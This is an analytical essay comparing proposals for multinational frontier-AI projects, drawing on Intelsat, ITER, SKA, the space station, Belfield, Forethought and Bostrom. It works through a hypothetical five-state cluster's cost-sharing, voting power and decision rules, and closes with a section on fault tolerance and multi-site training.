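The gigafactories and the Commission's AI for Science programme, which Hoos and Irgens describe as largely a bundle of research calls, have few of these features. EFAI also lacks some of them, because private partners provide most of its money and its computers are in several countries. The think tank's proposal has the single research centre but departs from the list by using private money, a board of politicians and a joint undertaking.

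Petropoulos and colleagues' case for a joint undertaking partly answers this objection, although they were not replying to it directly. They are probably right that a joint undertaking would be faster to create. But EuroHPC's gigafactories show that setting up the legal body quickly does not mean the cluster will be built quickly. Nor does it secure decades of funding. Most of the EU's planned gigafactory funding still depends on its next budget, and Hoos and Irgens want a treaty to prevent this kind of uncertainty.

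A laboratory that only studied safety would need less computing power, but it would depend on the companies whose models it studied. Chatham House warns that such a laboratory would probably not control the most capable systems, so companies would have to share data and design details that they prefer to keep secret. The laboratory's researchers might also notice less than those inside the companies. But a single public body could perhaps negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them, which no one company could do.

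### An American-led partnership

Belfield also argues from rising costs, but would put the United States in charge. If the largest clusters cost hundreds of billions of dollars, the American government could share the cost with allied governments, technology companies and large investors. Governments would probably borrow their share, and lenders might prefer debt spread among several treasuries to one country taking on all of it.

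Belfield's model for a joint project is the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin leads the work, and companies in the partner countries supply parts. The partner countries fall into three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Allies could also contribute things the United States needs. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have essential chip-making companies, Britain and Canada have AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of cheap electricity for industry.

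The clusters would still be in the United States, and American agencies would run their security. Belfield considers spreading one cluster over several countries, but expects this to be less efficient, less secure and harder to monitor. In one experiment, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites.

Belfield also considers three voting systems: consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted partly by financial contribution, as at the World Bank. Each could cause deadlock or let other members outvote the United States, so Belfield thinks the United States would more likely make the decisions itself after informing or consulting its partners. Partners that disagreed could complain or leave.

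The partnership would begin with one pilot cluster and one frontier model. Partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, because companies would already have bought the current generation. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to build a larger cluster. Later they might bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership, partly by giving the partnership priority access to new chips.

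Users in partner countries could run the model remotely, or the project could send its weights to licensed organisations in each country. Belfield compares the second option to an enrichment plant supplying uranium to nuclear power stations. Inspectors would have to check that nobody copied the weights or retrained the model for dangerous uses.

Belfield uses personal judgement to rank this partnership against a private project and a purely American government project on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on five, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. The security concern is that an ally might let in a spy, as Britain did with Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield argues that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with its closest allies and could insist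 on the same standards for this project.

The allies' right to leave may be worth less than Belfield suggests. ESA can refuse to carry out a joint decision in Europe's Columbus module, but an ally that had paid for chips in an American data centre would have no similar power. Countries that supply chip-making equipment would keep more influence, because the cluster would need new chips every few years.

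### Intelsat, where members bought shares

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that Intelsat is a neglected precedent for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that performs as well as the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant intellectual work. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites, and its members owned shares in a common system instead of supplying parts of it.

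In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all of America's international telephone calls, told regulators it planned a satellite network of its own. Officials feared the company would ignore poorer countries, whose loyalty the United States was trying to win from the Soviet Union. They also wanted a quick success in the space race. In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of 15, to build a global system with other countries.

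The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements two years later. Members invested capital, earned a return on it and paid to use the satellites. They also got free access to the system's inventions and technical data, and could own the ground stations on their territory. COMSAT managed the network and bought the satellites from other companies through competitive contracts.

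Firms from member countries were meant to receive contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. This is a much weaker promise than the SKA's fair work return.

A country's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. Investment and votes both broadly followed use, so the heaviest users paid the most and had the most say. The method favoured the United States, which was the largest user of international telephony and could also count domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii.

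Forethought puts the initial American share of the votes at 60.1%. Countries that joined later could together hold at most 17%, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because reducing a 60.1% share by 17% leaves 49.9%. The starting share was probably nearer 61%.

The United States still needed allies for 14 kinds of important decision, which required its own votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions, but could not block them if the other three sided with the United States. In practice, most decisions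 were unanimous.

Intelsat worked quickly. It launched its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after countries signed its founding agreements, although COMSAT had ordered the satellite before then. By 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

### How the American share fell

The Europeans had accepted American control in 1964 partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. They expected the American technical lead to shrink. The Americans expected the same, but cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. They got the type they wanted, a high-altitude satellite that stays above the same point on the Earth and needs simpler ground stations than AT&T's design.

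Talks on permanent agreements began in February 1969, and the agreements took effect four years later. They capped the American vote at 40% regardless of use and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. Each country got one vote in a new assembly, while investors' votes still depended on use. The agreements also made it easier for members to set up separate regional networks, which the interim agreements had not allowed.

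Countries set up their own satellite systems in the 1970s, regional groups followed in the 1980s, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. To compete, Intelsat had to cut its prices in rich countries. Its rules against price discrimination then forced it to cut them in poor countries too, where it could have charged much more. The United States also had less reason to support Intelsat once the Cold War was over. The members privatised it in 2001.

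Forethought concludes that a multilateral project can build an important commercial technology and benefit both the United States and its allies. That seems fair, since Intelsat met its original aims and kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. But the 1964 Intelsat deal was reached quickly partly because European governments had a weaker bargaining position. They considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and settled for the best terms they could get.

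American AI companies depend more on allies than COMSAT did. Forethought notes that nobody can currently replace Taiwan's TSMC or the Netherlands' ASML in the chip supply chain. This dependence gives allies more reason to expect a good deal, but it could slow negotiations. AI also has more military uses than communications satellites, and American export rules made it hard even for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellite programmes.

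### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a draft treaty based on the precedent. The paper describes itself as work in progress and its specifics as "almost certainly off-base", but suggests that a concrete plan would be useful if political opinion suddenly changed.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have essential chip companies. Taiwan would not be a founder, even though TSMC is based there, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join later.

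Members would pay in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for all countries that followed its rules, dividing half of it equally and half by population. It would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. The most important decisions, such as when to deploy a model, release its weights or change its basic instructions, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the second condition, the only one that counts small founders equally with the United States.

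The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. The aim is a lead large enough for the project to slow down at a dangerous moment without a competitor overtaking it.

Members would also have to ban frontier training outside the project. The draft sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations for training a model, about 50 times what was used for GPT-4. A developer could exceed it only with permission, and would have to accept checks that the model could not do much AI research on its own. As developers learned to train good models with less computing power, more of those models would fall below the limit, so the draft allows the organisation to change it.

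Countries that stayed outside but obeyed the limit would receive part of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that neither joined nor obeyed the limit.

Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Nobody could then decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had built AGI.

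Splitting the weights protects a stored copy better than one in use. To run the model, the project has to reassemble the weights, and half the computers that could do so would be in the United States. The switches also need more detailed rules, because if any founder could use them alone, each would have a de facto veto over the whole project.

The draft postpones a permanent settlement until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. The promise of later talks was worth more to Intelsat's smaller members, because they knew talks would begin within a few years and expected to be stronger by then. If AGI greatly increased American power, allies might have little bargaining power left.

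The Forethought paper also covers the risks of bureaucracy and concentrated power. According to the paper, an international project might be slower than the likely alternatives, private companies or a purely American project. But it would be harder for one government to use as a tool of dictatorship, and a monopoly could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

Other proposals call even more strongly for a single project. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for merging frontier efforts into one secure and transparent project. An earlier proposal, described in *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, would give one multilateral laboratory called MAGIC the exclusive right to do high-risk AI research.

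### Shares that anyone can buy

Governments could also leave AI development to companies and let the whole world invest in them. Bostrom (2025) proposes this as a more practical alternative in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Private individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, including America's rivals, could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Each company's home government would regulate safety but promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell.

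Bostrom's main reason is that company law and property rights already exist and have proved robust, whereas a new treaty organisation would be slow to create and largely untested. Private investors could also provide much of the money. If powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose the company being seized.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a national project. An American government project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who live elsewhere. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything, such a project would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that world share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal.

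A shareholder's voting power may also differ from its stake. Bostrom suggests several classes of share, and gives an example in which some carry one vote and others 1,000. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would control 91% of the votes. A foreign government with 20% of the company, all in ordinary shares, would have less than 2%. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the basic model doesn't ensure this.

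The company could discourage a seizure by putting data centres in several countries and making them depend on regular coded messages from foreign governments. The data centres would keep running as long as enough of those governments sent messages, so a large group of countries could stop them but no single country could. Forethought's project could use the same method to prevent one founder from shutting everything down.

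Bostrom thinks a "CERN for AGI" would struggle to prevent espionage among its international staff and might not keep up with companies. A project modeled on Intelsat would at least give its members a financial return. He concedes that governments might see it as more legitimate than a company, and that its members could probably avoid American taxes on their profits.

| Proposal | Money | Data centres | Votes | Weights |
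|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, states and companies | One to five hubs | Partly weighted by investment | Laboratory, with licences for approved companies |
| Belfield | Hundreds of billions of dollars if the pilot succeeds, from governments and companies | United States | None for allies | Project, and possibly licensed bodies in partner countries |
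| Forethought | Members and investors, in proportion to their shares | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | By share, with 52% for the United States | Split among the founders |
| Bostrom | Mostly private investors and state funds | Several countries if practicable | By number and class of share | Company |

### Would a joint laboratory distract from regulation?

The LessWrong post argues that campaigners should drop the idea of a joint laboratory and seek binding limits on dangerous AI ("red lines"), followed by an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It argues that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, which more research would not supply.

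The post's author thinks the "CERN for AI" that governments might actually fund is a new European laboratory trying to catch up, which would stay two or three generations behind and do little for safety. In the author's view, pausing development and merging all the leading companies into one project would do much more. The author would support that but does not expect it, because even Mistral, a French company well behind the leaders, would resist a merger.

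Red lines already have some support. At a summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to define which risks they would treat as intolerable, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for international oversight. So far these are only promises and speeches, which the post partly acknowledges by arguing that red lines must be binding.

Belfield and Forethought both combine the two approaches. Belfield's paper proposes an inspection agency and chip export controls alongside the partnership, and suggests that the agency could inspect the partnership. Forethought's draft pairs the laboratory with a ban on training outside it. Chatham House also thinks a joint laboratory could complement regulation but not replace it.

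The claim that a CERN for AI distracts from an IAEA for AI is weaker than the claim that a catch-up laboratory would not improve safety. In the comments, the post's author says that people who work on AI safety mostly discuss an IAEA, while European industrial policymakers discuss a CERN. If so, dropping the laboratory would not automatically win those policymakers over to red lines, though it might free some of their money and attention.

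### Bargaining for access instead

Middle powers might also gain more from using the leverage they already have than from helping to train a joint model. The comments under the LessWrong post mention *Europe 2031*, a scenario from the Arq Foundation in which Europe pursues technological independence but fails to build leverage.

According to Forethought's 2026 proposal, allies could threaten to withhold chip-making machines from the United States, sell them to China, stop their citizens from working on American projects or close their markets to American AI. Forethought and Belfield see such leverage mainly as a way into a joint project. A government could instead use it to demand guaranteed chip deliveries or reliable access to the best models, without paying for a cluster.

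Belfield doubts that allies could push very hard, because those in East Asia rely on the United States for their defence. Their leverage might also fade. Forethought points out that the United States could develop its own chip industry or already own enough chips to build AGI. Countries that want to bargain should therefore do it early.

Bargaining for access to a model is much cheaper than building a laboratory, but access to a model on someone else's computers lasts only as long as the owner allows it. Bargaining works best for the few countries with something irreplaceable to withhold. Most European states have no equivalent of ASML, so they would probably have to negotiate together, as European governments did over Intelsat.

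## What would each set of rules give the partners in a joint cluster?

In this invented example, five states, A to E, agree to build an AI cluster for €40 billion. A pays €20 billion (50%), B €8 billion (20%), C €6 billion (15%), D €4 billion (10%) and E €2 billion (5%). The total is slightly more than the €30–35 billion that Petropoulos and colleagues want for the first three years of a European laboratory.

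At Epoch AI's prices, this would buy about 1.2 gigawatts of computing equipment, roughly as much as Colossus 2 has. About €27.4 billion would go on servers and networking, and €12.6 billion on land, buildings and utility works. Running costs, mostly electricity, would add about €0.7 billion a year. The cluster is in A unless stated otherwise.

### Which parts the partners can split

Partners can test whether a part of the cluster can be split among them by asking how one partner's late delivery would affect the others.

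| Part | Easy to split? | If one partner's share is late |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Yes, for separate jobs | The other sites can open |
| Power, buildings and cooling | Yes, one building at a time | The other buildings can open |
| Staff | Yes, by team | One team is short of people |
| Data | Yes, by language or subject | The model may be weaker in that area |
| Evaluation | Yes, and separate teams may find different faults | The model gets fewer tests before release |
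| Chips and the network between them | Not for a single training run | The run starts late or has to be smaller |
| The training run | No | Everyone waits for the result |

If each partner buys some of the chips, one partner's slow chips can delay the whole run. Suppose E supplies 5% of the chips and they work at half the speed of the rest. If engineers give every chip the same amount of work, the faster chips have to wait for E's at each step, and the run takes twice as long. Engineers could instead give E's chips less work, or leave them out and lose only 5% of the chips.

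Splitting a training run between distant sites is slow too. At the rates in the experiment Belfield cites, a three-month run would take five to seven months. Once the model is trained, the partners can run separate copies wherever they have enough suitable chips.

### What land, power and chips are worth

Land is worth very little compared with chips. At a hypothetical €500,000 a hectare, a 400-hectare site would be worth €200 million, a tenth of what E owes.

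Electricity is worth more. The cluster would use about €630 million of electricity a year, so five years' supply would cost about €3.2 billion. Because the partner would supply it gradually, it is worth about €2.5 billion today at an interest rate of 8%. That would cover E's contribution but not D's. It would also not reduce the €40 billion construction bill, which the other partners would still have to pay at the start. In cash, €2.5 billion would buy about 9% of the servers and network.

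These prices understate the value of power where it is scarce. Epoch AI estimates the annual charge for servers and network at 24% of their price, or about €6.6 billion here. If the chips sat idle for a year without a grid connection, the partners would waste roughly that much, ten times the annual electricity bill. A partner with a connection ready could reasonably ask for more credit than the electricity alone would earn.

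The gigafactory scheme avoids this argument by leaving sites out of the calculation. EuroHPC JU explains in its FAQ that the costs it counts include chips, storage, network, racks and their dedicated cooling, but not the building or general utilities.

### The space station rule: own what you supply

A spends €12.6 billion to provide the site and its other €7.4 billion on servers. B, C, D and E install their own equipment, worth €20 billion in all. They would need to agree on one make of chip to train a model together.

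The other four depend on A's power and cooling, so they give A some of their computing time. Europe and Japan each gave up 49% of their station laboratories in a similar exchange. At that rate, A would get 63% of the hours while paying half the cost. Hours would match payments if the others gave up only 32%, but a host like A could bargain for more.

Each partner's share of the hours would also determine its share of the common running costs. B would owe about €110 million a year and E just under €30 million, which E could pay by lending engineers.

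A would chair the joint board and could make a decision alone if the partners failed to agree in time. But B would own 29% of the computing equipment, and A could not use B's servers without B's consent. By withholding them, B could force A to train a smaller model or take longer, but could not stop A from training one.

### The telescope rule: pay cash and win contracts

Under the SKA rule, all five partners pay into a common budget, and a joint organisation buys and owns the cluster. Each partner's share of the cluster's hours matches its share of the budget. If the partners closed the organisation, it would sell its assets and divide the proceeds in proportion to what each had paid, as the SKA's founding treaty provides.

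Each partner would pay the same percentage again to replace the chips, because the SKA counts upgrades as running costs. E's share of a complete new set would be about €1.4 billion at today's prices.

Fair work return would be the hardest part to copy. If the partners promised each other work worth 70% of their contributions, as SKA members can expect, firms in B, C, D and E would be due €14 billion. If A's companies supplied all the servers and network, only €12.6 billion of other work would remain, so the organisation could not keep its promise even if A's firms won none of it. If the equipment came from outside the partnership, A's firms would be due another €14 billion. A reserve for unexpected costs would reduce these amounts a little, and firms in the smaller states could assemble some of the servers. Even so, a promise nearer 30% would be more realistic.

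Each partner has one vote, and ordinary decisions need two-thirds of the votes. When all five partners vote, that means four votes, so any two partners can block a decision. The budget also needs two-thirds of the votes when they are weighted by contribution, so A can block it alone.

### The reactor rule: earn credits for parts

Under the ITER rule, the partners agree on a value for each component before anyone orders it, and a central organisation runs the assembled cluster. B earns €8 billion of credit for supplying a fixed quantity of servers. If the servers cost B €10 billion, B pays the extra €2 billion and gets no extra votes.

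A fall in prices is more likely to cause trouble. If prices drop by a quarter before B places its order, B saves €2 billion and keeps its 20% share. B would therefore have a reason to wait, or to deliver older chips. The partners would need to specify performance and a delivery date, and reduce the credit for late equipment.

The ITER Agreement lists both components and staff lent by members as contributions in kind, according to the text published by Garant, a Russian legal database. Counting staff this way would suit a partner with good researchers but no chip industry.

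ITER says its members will share the experimental results and any intellectual property the project generates. Under the same rule, partners in a joint cluster would share the model instead of dividing the hours, which could entitle E to the complete model for 5% of the cost. That would be an excellent bargain for E, but it would also mean the weights could be stolen from any of five places.

Where ITER's rules do not require unanimity, members must try to reach consensus before voting, according to the clauses in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts*. If votes were proportional to payments, with a two-thirds threshold like ITER's, A could block a decision alone, and B could block one with either C or both D and E.

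### The satellite rule: shares follow use

Intelsat's permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), made the organisation the owner of the satellites. Each investor's share matched its share of use. The accompanying operating agreement (published online by the Government of Malta) required the shares to be recalculated every March from the charges for the previous six months.

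Suppose C accounts for 25% of the use in the first year and A for only 40%. C then has to buy another 10% of the cluster, and A has to sell it. If the accounts value the cluster at €32 billion after depreciation and debts, C pays A €3.2 billion. C could ask to keep a smaller share only if another partner agreed to take a larger one.

All users pay the same price for the same type of service. The organisation spends the income on running costs first, then repays the investors' capital and pays them a return on it. A partner that invests a lot and uses little can therefore get some of its money back, which neither the SKA nor ITER offers.

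This rule suits a cluster that runs finished models for customers, because the organisation can measure what each partner uses. It suits a joint training run poorly, because the run may fill the cluster for months and produce one model for all five partners. A rich partner could also gain votes by buying more hours.

Intelsat limited that danger by counting only certain kinds of traffic, mainly international public services, towards votes. It also capped each governor on its board at 40% of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others. Under these rules, A would start with 40% of the votes, B 22.5%, C 17.5%, D 12.5% and E 7.5%.

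Important decisions needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The second option made sense for a board of about 20, but on a board of five, all but three is only two, so D and E could overrule everyone else. The partners should leave that option out. A alone, or any two of the others together, could then block a decision.

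### The gigafactory rule: promise to buy

Companies raise the whole €40 billion, and the five governments promise to buy computing time once the cluster works. If the EU contributes the scheme's full 17% of the equipment's cost and the governments match it, the promise is worth 34% of that cost, or €9.3 billion.

Because the governments pay over about five years, EuroHPC's method adds an allowance for the companies' cost of capital. At 8% a year, the total would be about €11.7 billion. E would pay roughly €117 million a year instead of €2 billion at the start. If the companies sold time at cost, the allowance would raise the governments' share of the hours from about a fifth to about a quarter.

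The actual scheme is much smaller. The preliminary terms in EuroHPC JU's slides, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), cap public purchases at €2 billion for each large site. At cost, that would buy less than 5% of the hours on a €40 billion cluster.

The governments would own no equipment but could resell hours they did not need. Under the regulation on EUR-Lex, a substantial upgrade would extend the period of guaranteed access. Each funding government would have a seat on the public governance body, which could block a few decisions, such as a change of owner.

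Governments need a budget even for money they promise to pay later. In November 2026, EuroHPC postponed the bid deadline for building medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit their money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

| Rule | Who pays what | Who owns what | Access time for A, B, C, D and E | Who can block |
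|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | Each supplies its own equipment. A also supplies the site. All share running costs | Each owns what it supplies | 63, 15, 11, 7 and 4%, if the others give A 49% of their hours | Each partner controls its own servers. A breaks deadlocks on joint business |
| SKA | €20, 8, 6, 4 and 2 billion, mostly in cash | The joint organisation | 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5% | Any two. A alone on the budget. Anyone on matters needing unanimity |
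| ITER | Parts and staff with the same agreed values | The joint organisation, in this example | No separate shares. All receive the results | A alone, B with C, or B with D and E. Anyone on matters needing unanimity |
| Intelsat | The same at first, then adjusted every year | The joint organisation, with investors holding shares | Whatever each buys | A alone, or any two others |
| Gigafactory | About €11.7 billion over five years, divided in the same proportions | The companies | About 13, 5, 4, 3 and 1%. The companies sell the rest | The governance body on a few matters. Its contract sets the voting rule |

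The SKA rule is the simplest for a joint training project, if the partners accept a much weaker promise of contracts. The gigafactory rule is better for governments that mainly want computing time and don't need to control the cluster.

### How much a vote is worth

A partner with 20% of the votes can have more or less than 20% of the power. The Banzhaf index measures power by how often a partner's vote is decisive. A partner is decisive in a group if the group has enough votes to pass a decision with that partner but not without it. The partner's index is the number of possible groups in which it is decisive, divided by the total of those numbers for all partners.

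Suppose votes are proportional to payments and a decision needs more than 50%. A has exactly half the votes, so it needs any one of the other four partners, and those four cannot pass anything without A. There are 15 possible winning groups, and A is decisive in all of them because each would lose without it. B is decisive only when it is A's sole ally, because any larger group would still win without B. The same is true of C, D and E. A therefore holds 15 of the 19 decisive positions and each of the others holds one, even though B pays four times as much as E.

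Under a two-thirds rule, A needs at least another 16.7%. B can provide that alone, but C needs help from D or E. There are now 11 winning groups, and B and C gain power.

| Partner | Share of votes | More than 50% | Two-thirds | Two-thirds, and four of the five partners | Two-thirds, if D must also agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 15 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 20% | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 15% | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
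| D | 10% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 5% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All decisive positions | | 19 | 21 | 17 | 16 |

A small change in what a partner pays can greatly change its voting power. If A paid 51%, it could win every simple-majority vote alone, and the other partners' votes would never change the result. The 52% share that Forethought proposes for the United States would give it the same control over ordinary decisions.

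The smaller partners could gain power by always voting together. As a bloc, B, C, D and E would have 50%, so neither they nor A could pass anything without the other side. Forethought suggests, partly for this reason, that other countries form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. The bloc would be fragile, because A would need to win over only one member, perhaps by offering extra hours on the cluster or a large contract.

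The index treats every combination of partners as equally likely. Real governments have allies and rivals, so the index is better for comparing voting rules than for predicting votes.

### Power that does not come from votes

If the cluster moves to D, whose national grid would supply it, D still has 10% of the votes but can switch the cluster off. The last column of the table shows the case where the others can do nothing without D's agreement. D is then decisive as often as A. Its share of the decisive positions rises from 5% to 37.5%, while E's falls to zero.

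Suppose E is also home to the only company that makes an essential part of the chips. If E's consent is also required, A, D and E are each decisive three times, and B and C only once each. B then has a third of E's power, although it has paid four times as much.

Control of chips is a realistic source of power because many of the steps in making them depend on only a few companies. By contrast, Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear exporters' control list. A state may not need to be a partner to have this power. According to EuroHPC's slides, gigafactory operators would have to comply with any American restrictions on the use of American chips.

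These de facto vetoes are harder to use than a vote. D would lose its own computing time and might have to compensate the others. E could not easily disable installed chips, so its power would be greatest when the partners needed new ones. The other partners could protect themselves with an on-site power station, a stock of spare parts and a rule that any partner who leaves must keep essential equipment available, as Canada must on the space station.

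### Different majorities for different decisions

A single voting rule would be dangerous for this cluster, because under either a simple majority or a two-thirds rule, partner A could keep a training run going when all four other partners wanted to stop it. The partners could set a different threshold for each type of decision, depending on how much harm a wrong choice would do and whether they could reverse it.

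| Decision | A possible rule | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Two-thirds of votes by payment, and four of the five partners | A, or any two others |
| Admitting a partner | Unanimity | Anyone |
| Starting a large training run | Two-thirds of votes by payment, after a safety review | A, B with C, or B with D and E |
| Stopping a run | Any two partners can pause it for 14 days | Nobody, if two partners want a pause |
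| Releasing weights | Unanimity | Anyone |

A deadlock over the budget could close the cluster, so the previous year's budget should continue until the partners agree on a new one. The rule for admitting new partners should be stricter, because a new partner may gain access to the models as well as a share of the computing hours. SKA, ITER and CERN all require unanimity to admit new members.

Starting a large run commits months of computing time. Belfield suggests developers might first have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, much as operators of nuclear power stations do. The director could approve smaller experiments without a vote. Petropoulos and colleagues also propose an independent expert board to advise on scaling and deployment.

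Stopping a run should be easier than starting one, but there should still be limits. The cluster costs about €25 million a day to own and run, so a 14-day pause could waste almost €350 million if the chips were not used for anything else. Two partners might also use repeated pauses to bargain over something else. After a pause, the partners would therefore have to approve continuing the run by the same majority needed to start one, and nobody could pause it again without new evidence of danger.

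Releasing weights is the hardest decision to reverse, because other people can copy them immediately. Under Forethought's rule for major decisions, the other four partners could outvote B even if its security services had found a serious danger. Unanimity would let one partner delay the release of a harmless model, but the partners could still release it later. A unanimity rule would not stop a partner that already had a complete copy from releasing it, so the partners would have to decide before the first run where to keep the weights.

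## Would duplicate clusters or duplicate projects make frontier AI safer?

The five partners in the hypothetical cluster could spend part of their €40 billion on spare machines, a second site, or a second project with its own researchers and model. Spare machines keep training going when hardware breaks. A second site lets the partners continue if they lose the first, but gives thieves another target. A second project might expose the first one's mistakes, but might also cause its own accident.

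### Broken chips and saved work

In ordinary training, all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next, so one broken chip can stop thousands. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training an earlier generation of models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of a run on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78% of them.

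Engineers limit the damage with checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model partway through training. After a fault, software replaces the broken machine with a spare, reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats any work done since. Meta had automated this so thoroughly that its staff had to make major interventions only three times in the 54 days.

Restarting everything after a failure works less well in larger clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's later runs in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. They expected a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips, and a restart took up to 10 minutes, leaving as little as 8 minutes for training. Reconnecting the chips alone took about 200 seconds in a cluster of 98,000, compared with 17 seconds in one of 16,000.

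Meta divided the cluster into groups of several thousand chips and gave each group a full copy of the model, so that when a chip fails, only its group stops. The other groups keep training, and the stopped group copies the current model from them when it returns. This reduced the delay from 10 minutes to 3.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) took the idea further at Google in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. In their method, groups of chips train separately for a while, and a central program merges the results without waiting for slow or broken groups. The researchers simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that one failed every 26 seconds.

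| Chips | What stops after a fault | Time spent on useful training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | The whole run | More than 90% | Llama 3 run |
| About 32,000 | The whole run | 95–97% | Later Meta run |
| About 100,000 | The whole run | 44% | Meta's calculation from measured delays |
| About 100,000 | One group | 80% | Meta's calculation from measured delays |
| 1.2 million | The whole run, briefly, before it continues with fewer chips | 58% | Google simulation |
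| 1.2 million | One of eight groups | 88% | Google simulation |

The 44% figure may be too pessimistic. Meta's 32,000-chip run had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight chips, the same rate would stop a 100,000-chip cluster about every 50 minutes. Even if each interruption meant restarting the whole run, about 80% of the time would be left for training. Dividing the cluster into groups would help whichever figure is right.

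Spare machines do not protect against a fault that they share with the machines they replace. For example, a bug in the built-in software of Meta's storage drives stopped a growing number of them from saving data. Automatic systems could remove the affected servers, but a replacement with the same drives and software could fail in the same way.

Some faults also corrupt a calculation without stopping it. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly took on enormous values. A checkpoint saved after such an error contains the error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. To find such machines, Meta now runs identical calculations on different servers and compares the answers.

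Duplication inside a cluster reduces delivery failures at little cost, because most of the "spare" groups are doing useful work. It barely changes the risk of harmful failure, since the extra machines are protected by the same security and run the same model.

### Training across distant sites

Well-connected sites can now train a model together with far less delay than in the experiment Belfield cited in 2024, where a small model took about twice as long to train across separate sites. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips in one data centre, and then across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. By Nvidia's own figures, the split run was more than 96% as efficient as the single-site run. At that rate, a three-month run would take about four days longer.

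Companies already divide their largest training runs between buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has done this with more than 100,000 chips since it trained Llama 4. Each building works on different data, and the buildings exchange model weights and the adjustments to them. The most demanding communication stays inside each building, and only 11.3% of network traffic passes between them. Meta now wants to link regions more than 200 kilometres apart, because no single location can supply enough power for the runs it is planning.

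Other companies face the same limits. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect data centres in different regions. Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the two sites as supporting a single job.

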